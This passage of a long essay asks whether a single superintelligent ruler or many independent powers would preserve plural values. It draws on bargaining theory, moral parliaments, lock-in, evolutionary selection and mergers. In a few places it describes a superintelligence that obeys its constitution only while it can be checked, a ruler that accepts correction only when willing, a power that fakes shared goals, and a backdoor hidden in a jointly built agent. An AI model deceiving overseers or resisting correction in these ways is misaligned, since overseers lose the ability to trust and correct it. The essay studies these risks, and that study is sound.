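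The theorem doesn't fix the weights or the scale of anyone's utility function, and doubling every number in a utility function leaves the preferences it represents unchanged. Efficiency is little help in choosing the weights, since a machine that serves one party and ignores the other is also Pareto-optimal, as Critch (2017) points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*.

A positive weight doesn't guarantee anyone a share. Suppose that painters and sailors must share 100 units of resources, and that each group cares only about its own units. The painters are slightly more numerous, so the ruler gives them a weight of 0.51 and the sailors 0.49. If each group's utility is simply the number of units it gets, and the painters get x, the total is

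0.51x + 0.49(100 − x) = 49 + 0.02x

Each unit given to the painters raises the total, so the ruler gives all 100 to them. The sailors get nothing, even though the ruler counted their interests at almost full weight.

The result changes completely if each group has diminishing returns. With square-root utilities, the ruler maximises

0.51√x + 0.49√(100 − x)

and gives about 52 units to the painters and 48 to the sailors. A weighted sum therefore shares things out among groups that care less and less about extra resources, but it can sacrifice a group when others want more without limit. If the painters have linear utility, the sailors have square-root utility and the weights are equal, the painters get 99.75 units. The ruler could first rescale both utility functions so that owning everything counts as 1 for either group. That produces a split of 75 to 25, which is less extreme but still rewards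 the painters for being insatiable.

### Bargaining

Weighted sums can also rule out compromises. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) shows this with a diagram. In a numerical version, option A is worth 10 to the painters and 1 to the sailors, option B is worth 1 to the painters and 10 to the sailors, and option C, the compromise, is worth 5 to each. With equal weights, A and B each score 5.5 and C scores 5. Changing the weights raises either A or B and leaves C at 5, so no weights select C.

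The mathematician John Nash's solution to bargaining problems, published in 1950, multiplies instead of adding. It starts from a disagreement point, which is what each party would get without a deal, and picks the outcome with the largest product of the parties' gains over that point. If both sides would get zero without a deal, A and B each score 10 and C scores 25. For the painters and sailors with linear utilities, the product is

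x(100 − x)

The product of the two groups' gains is highest at 50 units each, where it equals 2,500. Giving everything to one group makes the product zero. The scale of the utility functions no longer matters, because doubling one group's utilities doubles the product for every split, so the best split stays the same. The ruler can still account for group size by raising each group's gain to the power of its weight. Weights of 0.51 and 0.49 then produce a 51 to 49 split, whereas the same weights gave the painters everything when the ruler added the weighted gains.

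The division now depends heavily on the disagreement point, which is what each group would get without a deal. If the painters could seize 40 units without a deal and the sailors none, the ruler maximises (x − 40)(100 − x) and gives the painters 70. Setting the disagreement point at zero for everyone is therefore a moral decision to ignore what the strong could have taken. But if the ruler took account of such threats, people would have a reason to exaggerate them, which Critch lists among the problems that a workable system of negotiation has to solve.

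If the ruler can use lotteries, Nash's rule doesn't guarantee that every group gets something. If the painters and sailors have linear utilities, tossing a coin for the whole 100 units gives each group 50 on average, and the product is again 2,500. The coin toss therefore scores as high as an even split, although it is certain to leave one group with nothing. In the example with three options, a coin toss between A and B gives each side 5.5 on average, for a product of 30.25, which is higher than the compromise's. Protecting several values therefore requires limits on the outcome itself, not just fair chances beforehand.

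### The moral parliament

Following a suggestion Bostrom made in 2006, Newberry and Ord developed their parliament for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is true. Each theory has delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person acts on the result. A ruler could borrow the method and allocate seats to the value systems its subjects hold.

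In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. She gives 40 per cent credence to the view that only human welfare matters, 30 per cent to a view that also counts pigs but not clams, 10 per cent to one that counts all animals, and 20 per cent to an absolute ban on pork. If she follows the most likely theory, she eats the pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she eats the linguine. Newberry and Ord expect a parliament to choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

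Whether a single agency can protect many values depends on the voting rule. Under simple majority rule, 51 painters in a parliament of 100 could outvote 49 sailors every time. Newberry and Ord prefer proportional chances voting, in which an option with 30 per cent of the votes has a 30 per cent chance of winning. If the painters and sailors each voted to take all 100 units, the painters would have a 51 per cent chance of getting them. If each side's utility is the square root of the units it receives, that gamble is worth 5.1 to the painters and 4.9 to the sailors. A deal to split the units 51 to 49 is worth about 7.1 to the painters and 7.0 to the sailors, so both sides have a strong reason to make it.

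If bargaining fails, the lottery might select an option that almost everyone hates. Newberry and Ord avoid this by having the delegates believe that a lottery will decide, so that they compromise, when in fact the option with the most votes wins. This is harmless when the delegates are imaginary, but a ruler that tried it on real people would have to deceive them about how it governs. Newberry and Ord accept that real delegates would eventually find out.

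The parliament's majority preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose a third of the delegates rank three options A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If the parliament votes on two options at a time, whoever sets the agenda can decide which one wins. Settling everything in one negotiation would avoid this, but Newberry and Ord think it would be far too complex to give a person much practical guidance. A superintelligence might cope better, but a single negotiation about the entire future would bind later generations to a deal they had no part in. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, replace the analogy with formal bargaining theory, which makes the parliament more precise but brings back the need to choose a disagreement point.

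### What people would want if they knew more

So far, the ruler has taken people's values as they are. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should instead act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up closer together and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act where these predicted wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. In one of his examples, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. An AI that serves Fred's volition would give him box B.

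Yudkowsky wanted a wish to count for more when it blocked an action than when it called for one. He also meant the process to be only a starting point that could set up its own replacement. If people's extrapolated wishes agreed on little more than peace and the freedom to differ, the AI might become Nozick's central authority.

Whether the proposal protects many values depends on how extrapolation changes them. If people would still disagree after learning more, the AI does very little, so their differences survive. If they would come to agree, the AI no longer takes the old variety of values into account, though their shared wish might be for a varied world. Consider a devout woman who would lose her faith if she were better informed. The AI follows the wishes of her better-informed self, so nothing in the process represents the faith she actually has. Yudkowsky could answer that she wouldn't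 want to base her life on a mistake, just as Fred doesn't want an empty box. But she can't check for the mistake the way Fred can open the box. She has only the AI's prediction of what she would come to believe.

An AI that acts on people's extrapolated wishes also needs a rule for how much protection a minority gets, because agreement comes in degrees. If it acts whenever 90 per cent of those wishes agree, it can override the other 10 per cent, but if it waits for unanimity, one person can stop it from preventing a war.

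### Why equal weights may not last

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that people agree on how likely each outcome is. If they don't, even a ruler that starts by giving everyone equal weight may end up serving only some of them.

In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will either split a cake between them or give all of it to one of them. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. But if they tell the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is more than the 20 from a split.

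A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this agreement. If Alice's weight is less than a third, Bob gets the whole cake whatever its colour, and if it is more than two thirds, she does. Anywhere between these values, the robot splits the cake. To be efficient, it has to change the weights as it learns:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability the person gave to what the robot saw

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the new weights are in the ratio 0.5 × 0.9 to 0.5 × 0.1, or 90 to 10, so Alice gets the cake. The calculation has the same form as Bayes' rule for revising beliefs, but it revises how much each person's interests count.

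Milder disagreements can have the same effect if they add up. Suppose Alice thinks each of two independent signals has a 60 per cent chance of being red, and Bob thinks each has a 40 per cent chance. A winner-takes-all bet on one signal isn't worth making, because each would expect only 18. With two signals, Alice's weight is 69 per cent if both are red, and she gets the whole cake. If the robot also gives Bob the whole cake when both are green and splits it when the signals differ, each expects 20.4, so both would agree to this in advance.

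Diminishing returns don't prevent the shift. If the painters and sailors have square-root utilities and equal weights, the efficient policy splits 100 units evenly between them. But if they disagree about one event as sharply as Alice and Bob disagree about the cake, the policy gives about 99 units to whichever side predicted the event correctly.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested a simple agent that follows this rule in a small grid world. The first party wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeeded. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that a fifth of its moves would slip. The agent set off towards goal 2. After eight consecutive successful moves, to which the second party would have assigned a probability of 0.17, it turned round and headed for goal 1. When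 moves could slip, the first slip reduced the first party's weight to zero.

Desai and colleagues also estimated how the losing side would see its prospects over time. The party that wanted goal 2 would have remained hopeful until the agent turned, when the party's expected reward fell sharply. They worry that a losing party might then be tempted to end the cooperation. A ruler that nobody can challenge solves this problem by preventing the losers from leaving, but it leaves them no better off.

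Each side accepts the bet because it expects to win, so neither is cheated. But predicting events well doesn't show that a group's values deserve more protection. A religious community that expects a miracle next year could lose nearly everything when it doesn't happen, and its children, who never made the bet, would lose too. The result also applies only to rulers that aim for efficiency as the parties judge it at the start, when they know each other's beliefs and still disagree. A ruler can refuse to settle such bets. The painters and sailors would then both think they were missing a favorable bet, but they would keep their equal weights.

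### Rules that favour some values

Some people object that no ruler can protect all values equally, because any ruler must decide what to forbid. Someone has to decide which views get seats in Newberry and Ord's parliament and how to count the votes, even though they call it a "value-neutral crucible". Nozick is open about what his framework excludes. It allows missionaries who hope to persuade everybody to live one way, but not "imperialistic" utopians who would force them to. Its right to leave also burdens communities that regard leaving as a grave sin.

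A ruler can take sides in a dispute by staying out of it. If one community thinks that digital minds can suffer and another uses them as unpaid labour, a ruler that lets each community decide for itself has sided with the second. In Perrier's model, the institution has to give each agent's welfare a weight, and an agent with a weight of zero doesn't count in judging whether an outcome is efficient. No weight is neutral between people who think the agent matters and people who don't.

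Defenders of liberal rules usually reply that a rule can be fair without having equal effects. A ban on conquest restricts a conqueror more than a gardener, but it protects them both from other conquerors. The conqueror may not care for this protection, so the reply won't convince everyone. Still, the objection defeats only the claim that a ruler can protect *all* values. A world that forbids conquest and slavery can contain thousands of religions, arts and ways of raising children. Every ruler forbids something, so someone who fears the loss of plurality should ask how much a ruler forbids and why.

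### Capture and drift

A ruler that starts with good rules may not keep them. The Palladium magazine essay *God Hates Singletons* argues that no agent could rule the world for long and keep its values, or even remain one agent. Any government needs specialised parts, such as armies, intelligence agencies and industries, and each part develops its own interests even if they all share the same ultimate values. A ruler of the whole world has no outside enemy to make these parts cooperate, so they compete and take control of the bodies meant to oversee them. Meanwhile, the ruler changes the world so much that the ruler's original concepts no longer fit it. According to the essay, this has happened to the American idea of liberty, which was clear in the eighteenth century and has since become ambiguous.

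Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) disagree. In *AGI and Lock-in*, they argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do everything people can at least as well and as cheaply, would make very stable institutions possible. Human officials always have some of their own desires, but an institution could give all its work to AIs designed to care only about its goals. It could store those goals in many places, with error correction to keep the copies exact. In a difficult case, it could start a fresh copy of the original AI, explain the situation, and ask for a ruling.

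The agency could also ask several AIs with slightly different backgrounds and follow the majority. If each of three AIs is wrong in one case in ten, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong in fewer than 3 per cent of cases. This method doesn't correct a flaw that all three inherited from their designers.

Palladium is right that every large organisation we know of has suffered from factions. But those organisations employed people, so they are weak evidence about what machines built for the purpose would do. The essay also relies on mathematical limits on what a system can prove about itself, and on the failure of researchers to design an AI that provably keeps its values. The lack of a proof that an AI will stay the same is not a proof that it will change. (If Palladium were right, a paperclip-maker couldn't hold on to its goal for long either, so fears of a permanently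 uniform future would also be exaggerated.)

The case for stability depends on making advanced AI reliably pursue the goals its designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to do this, and they argue only that a solution is feasible given enough time and effort. Their methods would also preserve bad goals as faithfully as good ones. If someone tampered with the ruler's values before the safeguards were in place, the backup copies would preserve the altered values.

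### Lock-in and the power to amend

More effective safeguards also make mistakes harder to correct. Finnveden and colleagues define "global value lock-in" as a moment after which everyone with power holds values from a much smaller set than before and is very unlikely to adopt any others. They think AGI-based institutions could pursue the same values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

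Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) explains how a dominant power could lock in a constitution. The power would train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then give the AGI authority over the military and the police. It would store copies of the AGI in several places and periodically reload the original to check that the working versions hadn't changed. Forethought compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, rather than the Supreme Court, what the US Constitution means. A constitution that protects many values could last this way, but so could its flaws; an AGI that had locked in the US Constitution in 1790 would still be enforcing slavery.

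The obvious remedy is an amendment procedure. An institution can be rigid about some things and flexible about others, and Finnveden and colleagues mention that its values could depend on certain people's decisions while remaining closed to every other influence. They think an AGI could preserve the goal that future decisions should be democratic. The ruler would then protect the voting procedure without determining the results. If amendments needed only a simple majority, the painters, with 51 per cent of the votes, could abolish the sailors' protections. Requiring two thirds would stop the painters from doing this alone, but it would also stop a similar majority that had discovered a real injustice from correcting it without help.

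Voting checks a ruler only if the voters' opinions are their own. If a ruler had designed its subjects to approve of it, they could vote every year and never change anything. Forethought suggests that moral progress may depend on new generations growing up without too much pressure to share their elders' views. If so, a ruler that wants to hear about its mistakes has to let people raise children who might disagree with it.

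The mixture of societies that Bostrom suggested is another safeguard, but it helps only if people in each society can learn what has worked in the others and are free to copy it. If a ruler kept a thousand societies sealed off from one another, they could not learn from each other, and the ruler might learn nothing from them either.

Preventing drift conflicts with allowing correction. A ruler persuaded by a good argument and one swayed by clever manipulation have both departed from their original values, so a check against those values would flag both. Finnveden and colleagues note that an extremely cautious institution could prevent drift by stopping all the reasoning that might cause it, including progress in philosophy. This would make its protections very secure but would also make its moral errors permanent.

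### When the protection would hold

A single agency could protect many values, but it must guarantee each group a minimum share as well as giving each value some weight. The ruler may not reduce that share, whatever the weighted sum, the lottery or the latest bet implies. The groups can still keep much of the gain from betting. When the painters and sailors bet with square-root utilities, each group's expected utility is about 9.1 from the unlimited bet and 7.1 from a fixed even split. If the ruler lets them bet but guarantees the loser 25 units, it is about 8.3.

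The ruler also needs a rule about who can claim a share, one that nobody can exploit by copying themselves or splitting a group in two. The rule has to leave something for people who come later with values that nobody holds yet. The ruler should forbid only serious harm to others, such as conquest and slavery. If a group's only goal is to turn everything into paperclips, the most the ruler can do to protect it is give it a share like anyone else's, while stopping it from taking more.

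No one, including the ruler, may manufacture consent by changing what people want. Perrier includes a condition of this kind, along with limits on how AIs may modify themselves and a requirement that institutions can verify what is really happening. Verification is especially hard because a superintelligence might follow its constitution exactly, but only for as long as anyone could check.

People must also be able to amend the rules, including the rules about the ruler, and the ruler must obey amendments it disagrees with. If it controls every weapon, amendments work only as long as it is willing to accept them, so its safeguards must preserve its willingness to accept correction along with its other values.

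## Whether independent powers would keep different values

If people can correct a superintelligent ruler only for as long as it lets them, having several independent successors may be safer than having one, but only if they keep wanting different things. The example of the hundred paperclip civilisations illustrates the risk that they won't, but it doesn't explain how a hundred independent powers would all come to want paperclips. Independent powers could end up with the same values in three main ways. Groups whose values help them grow could crowd out everyone else, capable agents could all discover the same moral truths, or rivals could agree to merge into a single agent with a compromise goal.

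### How growth crowds out values

Suppose that two populations start out equal in size. The spreaders care only about having as many descendants as possible, and grow by 2 per cent in each period. The musicians spend part of their income on concerts and grow by 1 per cent. After n periods, the ratio of spreaders to musicians is

(1.02 / 1.01)^n

After 100 periods, the spreaders outnumber the musicians by only 2.7 to 1, but after 1,000 periods the ratio is about 19,000 to 1. Nobody has attacked the musicians, and their population has grown by a factor of about 21,000. But the spreaders' population has grown by a factor of about 400 million, so the musicians have almost no influence wherever influence depends on numbers.

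Bostrom analysed such dangers in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), and in his paper on singletons he saw no firm reason to suppose that evolutionary pressures always push in desirable directions. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Farming is the main historical example. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farmland fed more people, so farmers tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. In the future, digital minds that compete for work could gradually lose whatever doesn't make them better at their jobs. In an extreme case Bostrom described, they could even stop being conscious, if consciousness didn't help them compete.

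The growth example relies on several assumptions:

1. Each generation inherits its parents' values.
2. The musicians' values are what slows their growth.
3. No group has a protected place where others can't compete with it.
4. Nobody redistributes resources from faster groups to slower ones.
5. There is always room to grow.

Small departures from these assumptions can change the result completely. If one in a thousand spreaders took up the musicians' values in each period, the musicians' share would never fall below about a tenth. Redistribution would also work. If the two growth rates are taken as growth in wealth, transferring about half a per cent of the spreaders' wealth to the musicians in each period would keep the groups equal forever. But collecting the transfer would require either a common authority or an agreement that the spreaders can't break. Anyone who wants independent powers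 in order to preserve many values may therefore have to accept less independence.

*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) also points out that nothing can reproduce exponentially forever, because each entity takes up space. At 2 per cent growth per period, one spreader would have about 10^86 descendants after 10,000 periods, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once space runs out, the spreaders can increase their share only by taking space from the musicians, and the ability to defend territory matters more than the birth rate.

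### The race to the next star

Space travel could delay that moment for a very long time, at least at the outer edge of settlement. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models colonists who land at "oases" such as stars, build up resources there, and launch "seeds" towards other oases. The first seed to reach an oasis keeps it. Hanson argues that whoever can sustain the highest average speed will eventually dominate the leading edge.

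To see why, suppose that each colony at the edge launches 1,000 seeds, and that on average two of them found new colonies there. Some colonists could then launch a little sooner, with fewer seeds, and still replace themselves. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new edge. This goes on until there is no slack left and, on average, only one seed from each colony survives. In Hanson's notation, colonists at the edge maximise

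x / T, subject to G ≥ 1

where x is the distance between one generation of colonies and the next, T is the time between them, and G is the average number of new colonies that each colony founds. Colonists who paused at the edge to hold concerts would fall behind.

Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, assumes that colonists' values vary or mutate enough for selection to work on them, and that colonies are free to act on their values. He also assumes that nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed stars, and he ignores differences in how hard stars are to defend. He writes that the mix of goals and habits among our descendants will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

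Selection could also favour restraint. In his 1998 paper, Hanson quotes the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, who argued that aggressive civilisations do not last long once they have apocalyptic weapons, so those that survive to colonise much of the galaxy are the least aggressive. Hanson thought astronomers were relying too much on intuition about how societies work. Whichever side is right, the survivors would treat their neighbours in similar ways, though they need not want the same things.

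### Powers that can wait

In the growth example, the musicians lose because they hold concerts while the race is still on. They could wait. If they grew at 2 per cent for 1,000 periods and held no concerts until the end, they would still be half of the population. They would also have about 19,000 times as much to spend on music as they would if they had played all along. Assadi traces this kind of argument to Carl Shulman in 2012. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, developed it the following year in *Why might the future be good?*

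Christiano imagines that he wants to fill the universe with happy people and a rival wants to fill it with copies of himself. Christiano would first gather resources much as the rival does, or join with others to stop him, rather than start making people happy while the rival expanded unchecked. He would then have a reasonable share to use later. Any long-term goal gives an agent the same reason to survive and expand, so selection favours patience, much as patient investors end up with most of the money, but doesn't favour one such goal over another.

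This pattern is hard to find in history, and Christiano offers two explanations. Animals mostly follow short-term drives and don't plan centuries ahead. People do plan, but they can't copy their values into their children, and a foundation meant to last has to keep hiring new staff, who gradually bring its values back towards those of the general population. Machines that could plan well and copy their values exactly would have neither problem.

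If this is right, selection could make independent powers behave alike for a billion years without making them want the same things. The spread of farming gives this some support, since the peoples who adopted it still spoke different languages and worshipped different gods.

But selection for patience still removes many values. Someone who mainly wants a good harvest this year, or a long life for themselves, has no reason to save for the distant future and will have little influence on it. Christiano is fairly optimistic about this because he expects people's long-term wishes to be mostly altruistic. He guesses that if people bargain successfully, a mixture of those wishes would be perhaps ten times worse, by his own standards, than his own values, and probably not a thousand times worse. Someone who objects to the loss of plurality might be less optimistic, since people live largely for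 things that are close to them.

A commenter on LessWrong asked why such machines would outcompete rivals that plan less far ahead, or even survive alongside them. Christiano answered that a competitor that cannot reason about the future looks weak in the long run, unless it wins some irreversible victory first, which is a large exception. He also admitted that he had not addressed the transition to machine intelligence, when values could change a lot quickly. The commenter replied that the machines with stable values that people manage to build in time may be too inefficient to survive against other designs, even if one could survive as a singleton.

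Another danger is that the powers never stop waiting to pursue their final goals. If a power that turns to music becomes easier to conquer, every power has a reason to wait for the others to relax first. They would all keep different final goals and never act on them. Their world would look the same as one in which everybody wanted only to expand, and it would be no better for anyone who had hoped for music.

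### Whether selection makes minds narrow

Selection might not favour single-minded agents. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that evolution gave animals many partly independent values and never combined them into one score. He uses Donald Campbell's term "vicarious selectors" for the mechanisms behind these values, because each does in advance what natural selection would otherwise do by killing the animal. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before it does harm. Pain, fear, curiosity and attachment also guide behaviour, and each tracks something different.

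Competition among powers would then tend to produce minds with many concerns. A reader commenting on Hanson's blog post *On Evolved Values* (2021) takes a position in between. The reader agrees that evolution will probably end in beings who consciously try to maximise their long-run fitness, but points out that natural selection also produced all the instincts we like.

The disagreement is about whether a mind that pursued fitness directly would beat a mind with a bundle of instincts. Heylighen thinks calculating the best action directly is impossible. Even in chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are about 4 × 10^88 possible sequences, more than there are particles in the universe. A mind therefore needs values to pick out the few possibilities worth considering.

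However, chess programs face the same explosion of possibilities, and they beat every human player while pursuing a single goal. They do this by estimating well which positions are promising. A spreader could make equally subtle judgments about what deserves attention, all for the sake of spreading. So Heylighen's argument shows that a capable mind must be complicated, but not that it must care about many things for their own sake.

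Even if he is right about that too, each power can value many things and all of them can still value the same things. If similar conditions select for similar sets of instincts, every power in the galaxy might end up caring about curiosity, attachment and play in roughly the same proportions. Their values would then have converged without narrowing to a single goal, and people who object to a uniform future would have much less to object to.

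### Discovering the same moral truths

Independent powers might also converge because they think well. Mathematicians who never meet can prove the same theorem, and perhaps capable agents would agree about morality in the same way. Assadi compares the idea to physics, which we can expect future people to understand very accurately. For this to give every power the same final goals, four things have to be true:

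1. Some moral claims are true whatever anybody thinks of them.
2. A capable agent can discover these truths by reasoning and investigation.
3. Every power would take the inquiry far enough to discover them.
4. An agent that discovers them is moved to act on them, even against its earlier goals.

The comparison with physics supports at most the first three premises. Knowing the temperature at which water boils doesn't make anybody want to boil water. Forethought offers a comparison with flight instead. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but people found one because they were aiming for it, and flight also evolved more than once in animals. So a narrow target can still be reached independently. But the engineers already wanted to fly, while a paperclip-maker doesn't want to be good. The third premise is also doubtful, since a power that had locked in its values might forbid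 the inquiry.

The orthogonality thesis directly challenges the fourth premise. Bostrom proposed in 2012 that an agent of more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal. A superintelligent paperclip-maker could understand moral philosophy better than any human and use it only to predict what philosophers will do. The thesis is compatible with the existence of moral truths, but if it is right, intelligence alone would not make an agent care about them.

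Heylighen rejects the orthogonality thesis because he thinks knowledge and values can't be separated in practice. They evolved together in living things, so what an animal notices depends on what matters to its survival. Language models learn both from human writing, and he argues that their answers therefore reflect the values of the people who wrote it. This may be a good reason to expect particular minds to have particular goals. But the thesis is about which minds are possible, and how animals and language models acquired their values doesn't rule out a mind that acquired its values in another way.

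For the same reason, the thesis gives no reason to expect that independent powers will keep different values. It implies that they *could* have almost any goals, but not which goals their makers will give them. A hundred superintelligences built to the same design might all want the same thing from the first day.

Assadi mentions two ways values could converge without any moral truths. One is that people may disagree mostly about facts. A socialist and a conservative who both want to benefit the public might agree on policy if they had better social science. The other is that people who disagree about more than facts might reach the same values if they all reflected in the same ideal way. Neither gives much reason to expect convergence between a machine that wants paperclips and one that wants staples. They could agree on every fact and still want different things, and there is no obvious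 reason why reflection would bring their goals closer together. There are strong reasons to doubt that reflection would produce agreement even among humans, as MacAskill and Moorhouse argued.

Even if all four premises are true, and the powers come to share their values by converging on the moral truth, this would lead to unified value only if that truth is narrow, something like "produce as much as possible of the single best experience". If friendship, knowledge and beauty are all good in themselves, a hundred powers that had discovered this would each protect all three.

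### Rivals who merge

Powers that never come to agree on values could still become one agent. Suppose two powers claim the same 100 units of resources. If they fight, the stronger has a 60 per cent chance of taking everything, and the war destroys 20 units. On average, then, war would leave the stronger power with 48 units and the weaker with 32. Any peaceful split that gives the stronger between 48 and 68 units is better for both, so an obvious deal is 60 to 40.

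Assadi describes how the favoured side can make fresh demands afterwards, because controlling 60 per cent of the resources has made it stronger. The weaker side foresees this and may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and no court can currently solve it between countries. It might help if both sides deposited large sums that they would forfeit by cheating. Bostrom and Shulman's idea of "treaty bots", robots that rivals build together to enforce an agreement on both of them, might also help.

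The two powers could go further and merge fully. They would build a successor whose goal gives weight to both sides' values, hand over their weapons and resources, and shut themselves down or submit to it. Neither could then make new demands. The merger would unify control completely, but it needn't unify values. A compromise between a musician and a mathematician can produce a world with both music and mathematics, if the formula for combining their goals doesn't give everything to one side. But a merger between a paperclip-maker and a staple-maker would produce two kinds of worthless objects.

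Some people expect advanced AIs to find merging easy. Yudkowsky has written that any system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent. The usual argument is that AIs could show each other their code and modify themselves to make their promises binding. Assadi is not convinced, because AIs that resemble today's neural networks may understand their own workings little better than we understand our brains.

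Building something with an enemy is also risky. In 2015 the Underhanded C Contest, a programming competition, asked for code that appeared to check honestly whether an object was a nuclear warhead but would help a country cheat on disarmament. The winning program changed how many bytes of data it analysed, so that an object with very little fissile material could pass as a warhead. The cheating country would then get credit for dismantling weapons it still had. Engineers from two rival powers could hide something similar in their joint agent. If one side succeeded, the merged agent would run the whole world by that side's values, and the other side would find out too late to stop it.

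### Paperclips anywhere and copies of oneself

How rivals behave after their values converge depends on whether the goal they share is impartial or self-centred. The hundred paperclip civilisations have an impartial goal, since none of them cares who makes the paperclips or where. Two powers that each want as many copies of *themselves* as possible have self-centred goals. We can describe those goals in the same words, but each power wants something the other doesn't.

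Suppose that one power can make 100 paperclips from a kilogram of iron and its neighbour can make 120. If both want as many paperclips as possible, no matter who makes them, the first should give the neighbour all its iron, and should even let itself be melted down for scrap if that produces more paperclips. Assadi argues more generally that when each member of a group benefits exactly as much as the group does, there can be no collective action problem in the strict sense. A shared impartial goal therefore tends to turn rivals into one coordinated agent, which is why Bostrom could count shared values as a kind of singleton. Such powers might set up a central authority just for efficiency, which would unify control as well.

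Independent powers that all wanted paperclips would still have to trust each other. A power that secretly wanted staples would have a strong reason to pretend to want paperclips so that it could collect the iron. Even a small difference in goals could make the powers rivals. If one counts plastic paperclips and another counts only steel ones, they would compete for any material that could become either.

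Two powers with the self-centred goal would never give each other iron. They might divide the galaxy by treaty or fight over it, but they would remain rivals however long they reflected. If they started out nearly identical, they would fill the galaxy with nearly identical minds and still be prepared to go to war over whose there should be more of. This world doesn't have unified value, because its powers serve different goals, but someone who objects to a uniform future would object to it almost as much as to a world that does.

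Selection and moral reflection can both make powers alike, but they tend to favour different kinds of goal. Selection favours whatever makes more of itself, so when it does shape goals, it probably makes them self-centred. Moral reflection is more likely to lead to impartial goals, because a moral truth usually applies to everyone. Selection could therefore make powers similar but leave them divided, since each would put itself first. Reflection could unite them while they still cared about many things.

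### Distance and defence

A power that can safely ignore its competitors can keep its values even if they slow its growth. The hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands kept their way of life long after farmers had taken over most of the good land on the continents, because for most of that time farmers had no ships that could reach them. Assadi treats this as an example of a strong defensive advantage.

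Space might provide similar islands. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will carry groups of galaxies so far apart that nothing in one can affect another. After that, spreaders in one group could not threaten musicians in another. But isolation preserves only the differences that exist when it begins, so the musicians would have to survive until then.

Weapons can protect a power whose economy is much smaller than its rivals'. North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's economic output but far more than a twentieth of its political influence, because it has nuclear weapons and enough artillery to devastate Seoul. But new technology could favour attackers. If only one country could block nuclear missiles, it might be able to conquer the world.

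According to Assadi, a strong defensive advantage is one of three things that could prevent an evolutionary future. Another is a world government, and the third is strong coordination among independent powers. If such a future is inevitable without any of them, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither)

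Someone who puts these at 60, 50 and 40 per cent should think an evolutionary future is at least 12 per cent likely. Assadi doesn't defend any particular numbers, but argues that ruling out such a future requires great confidence that at least one of the three safeguards will exist.

Only a world government requires unified control. The fishers of Alanya in Turkey shared their fishing grounds without it in the 1970s. They limited the number of licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots, and moved along one spot each day so that everyone got a turn at the best places. The fishers themselves watched for cheating. Interstellar powers might similarly agree to limit their growth, though a cheat many light years away would be much harder to catch than a fisher in the wrong spot.

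### Cultures that became alike without a ruler

Independent groups can also converge by copying each other. Hanson argues that this has already happened to human cultures, even though no world government brought it about. In a passage reprinted in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, he says that hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures were crushed into a few hundred national ones, which then gave way to a single dominant culture among the world's elites.

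Hanson doesn't think the surviving values won because they were fitter. In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution*, he describes cultural evolution as literally a kind of natural selection, but he thinks selection among cultures has become very weak. Because of health, wealth and peace, cultures hardly ever die any more, and differences in birth rates take centuries to have much effect. Admired activists also keep changing the culture in ways that have little to do with whether it can last. If he is right, the world's elites now share values that no competition has tested, and few other cultures are left to fall back on.

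The convergence is incomplete. Galor, Klemp and Wainstock (2026), in *Cultural Evolution*, find that societies descended from more diverse prehistoric populations remain more culturally diverse, although adapting to a common environment and common norms has made people more alike. Their evidence includes folklore, music, the way people picture common concepts, and the spread of norms and attitudes.

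Both findings could be true, because Hanson is mainly worried about elites, while Galor and colleagues measure variety across whole societies. Two countries can keep their own songs and stories for centuries after their governments come to want the same things, and the governments decide how each country uses its power.

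## What current AI models show about convergence

AI developers may be in a similar position to those governments. Several large companies and many smaller groups build advanced AI systems, and none controls the others. If an AI successor descends from one of these systems, competition among developers will widen the range of values it might have only if their systems have different values. No such successor exists yet, but researchers have begun to compare the language models behind today's chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Claude.

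Two systems can be similar in what they write, in the value judgements they state, or in the final goals they pursue when they act. Similarity at one level doesn't guarantee similarity at the next. Two columnists with the same style can disagree about politics, and a swindler and an honest shopkeeper can both praise honesty. An objection to unified value is about final goals, which are much harder to measure than words.

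### Similar answers

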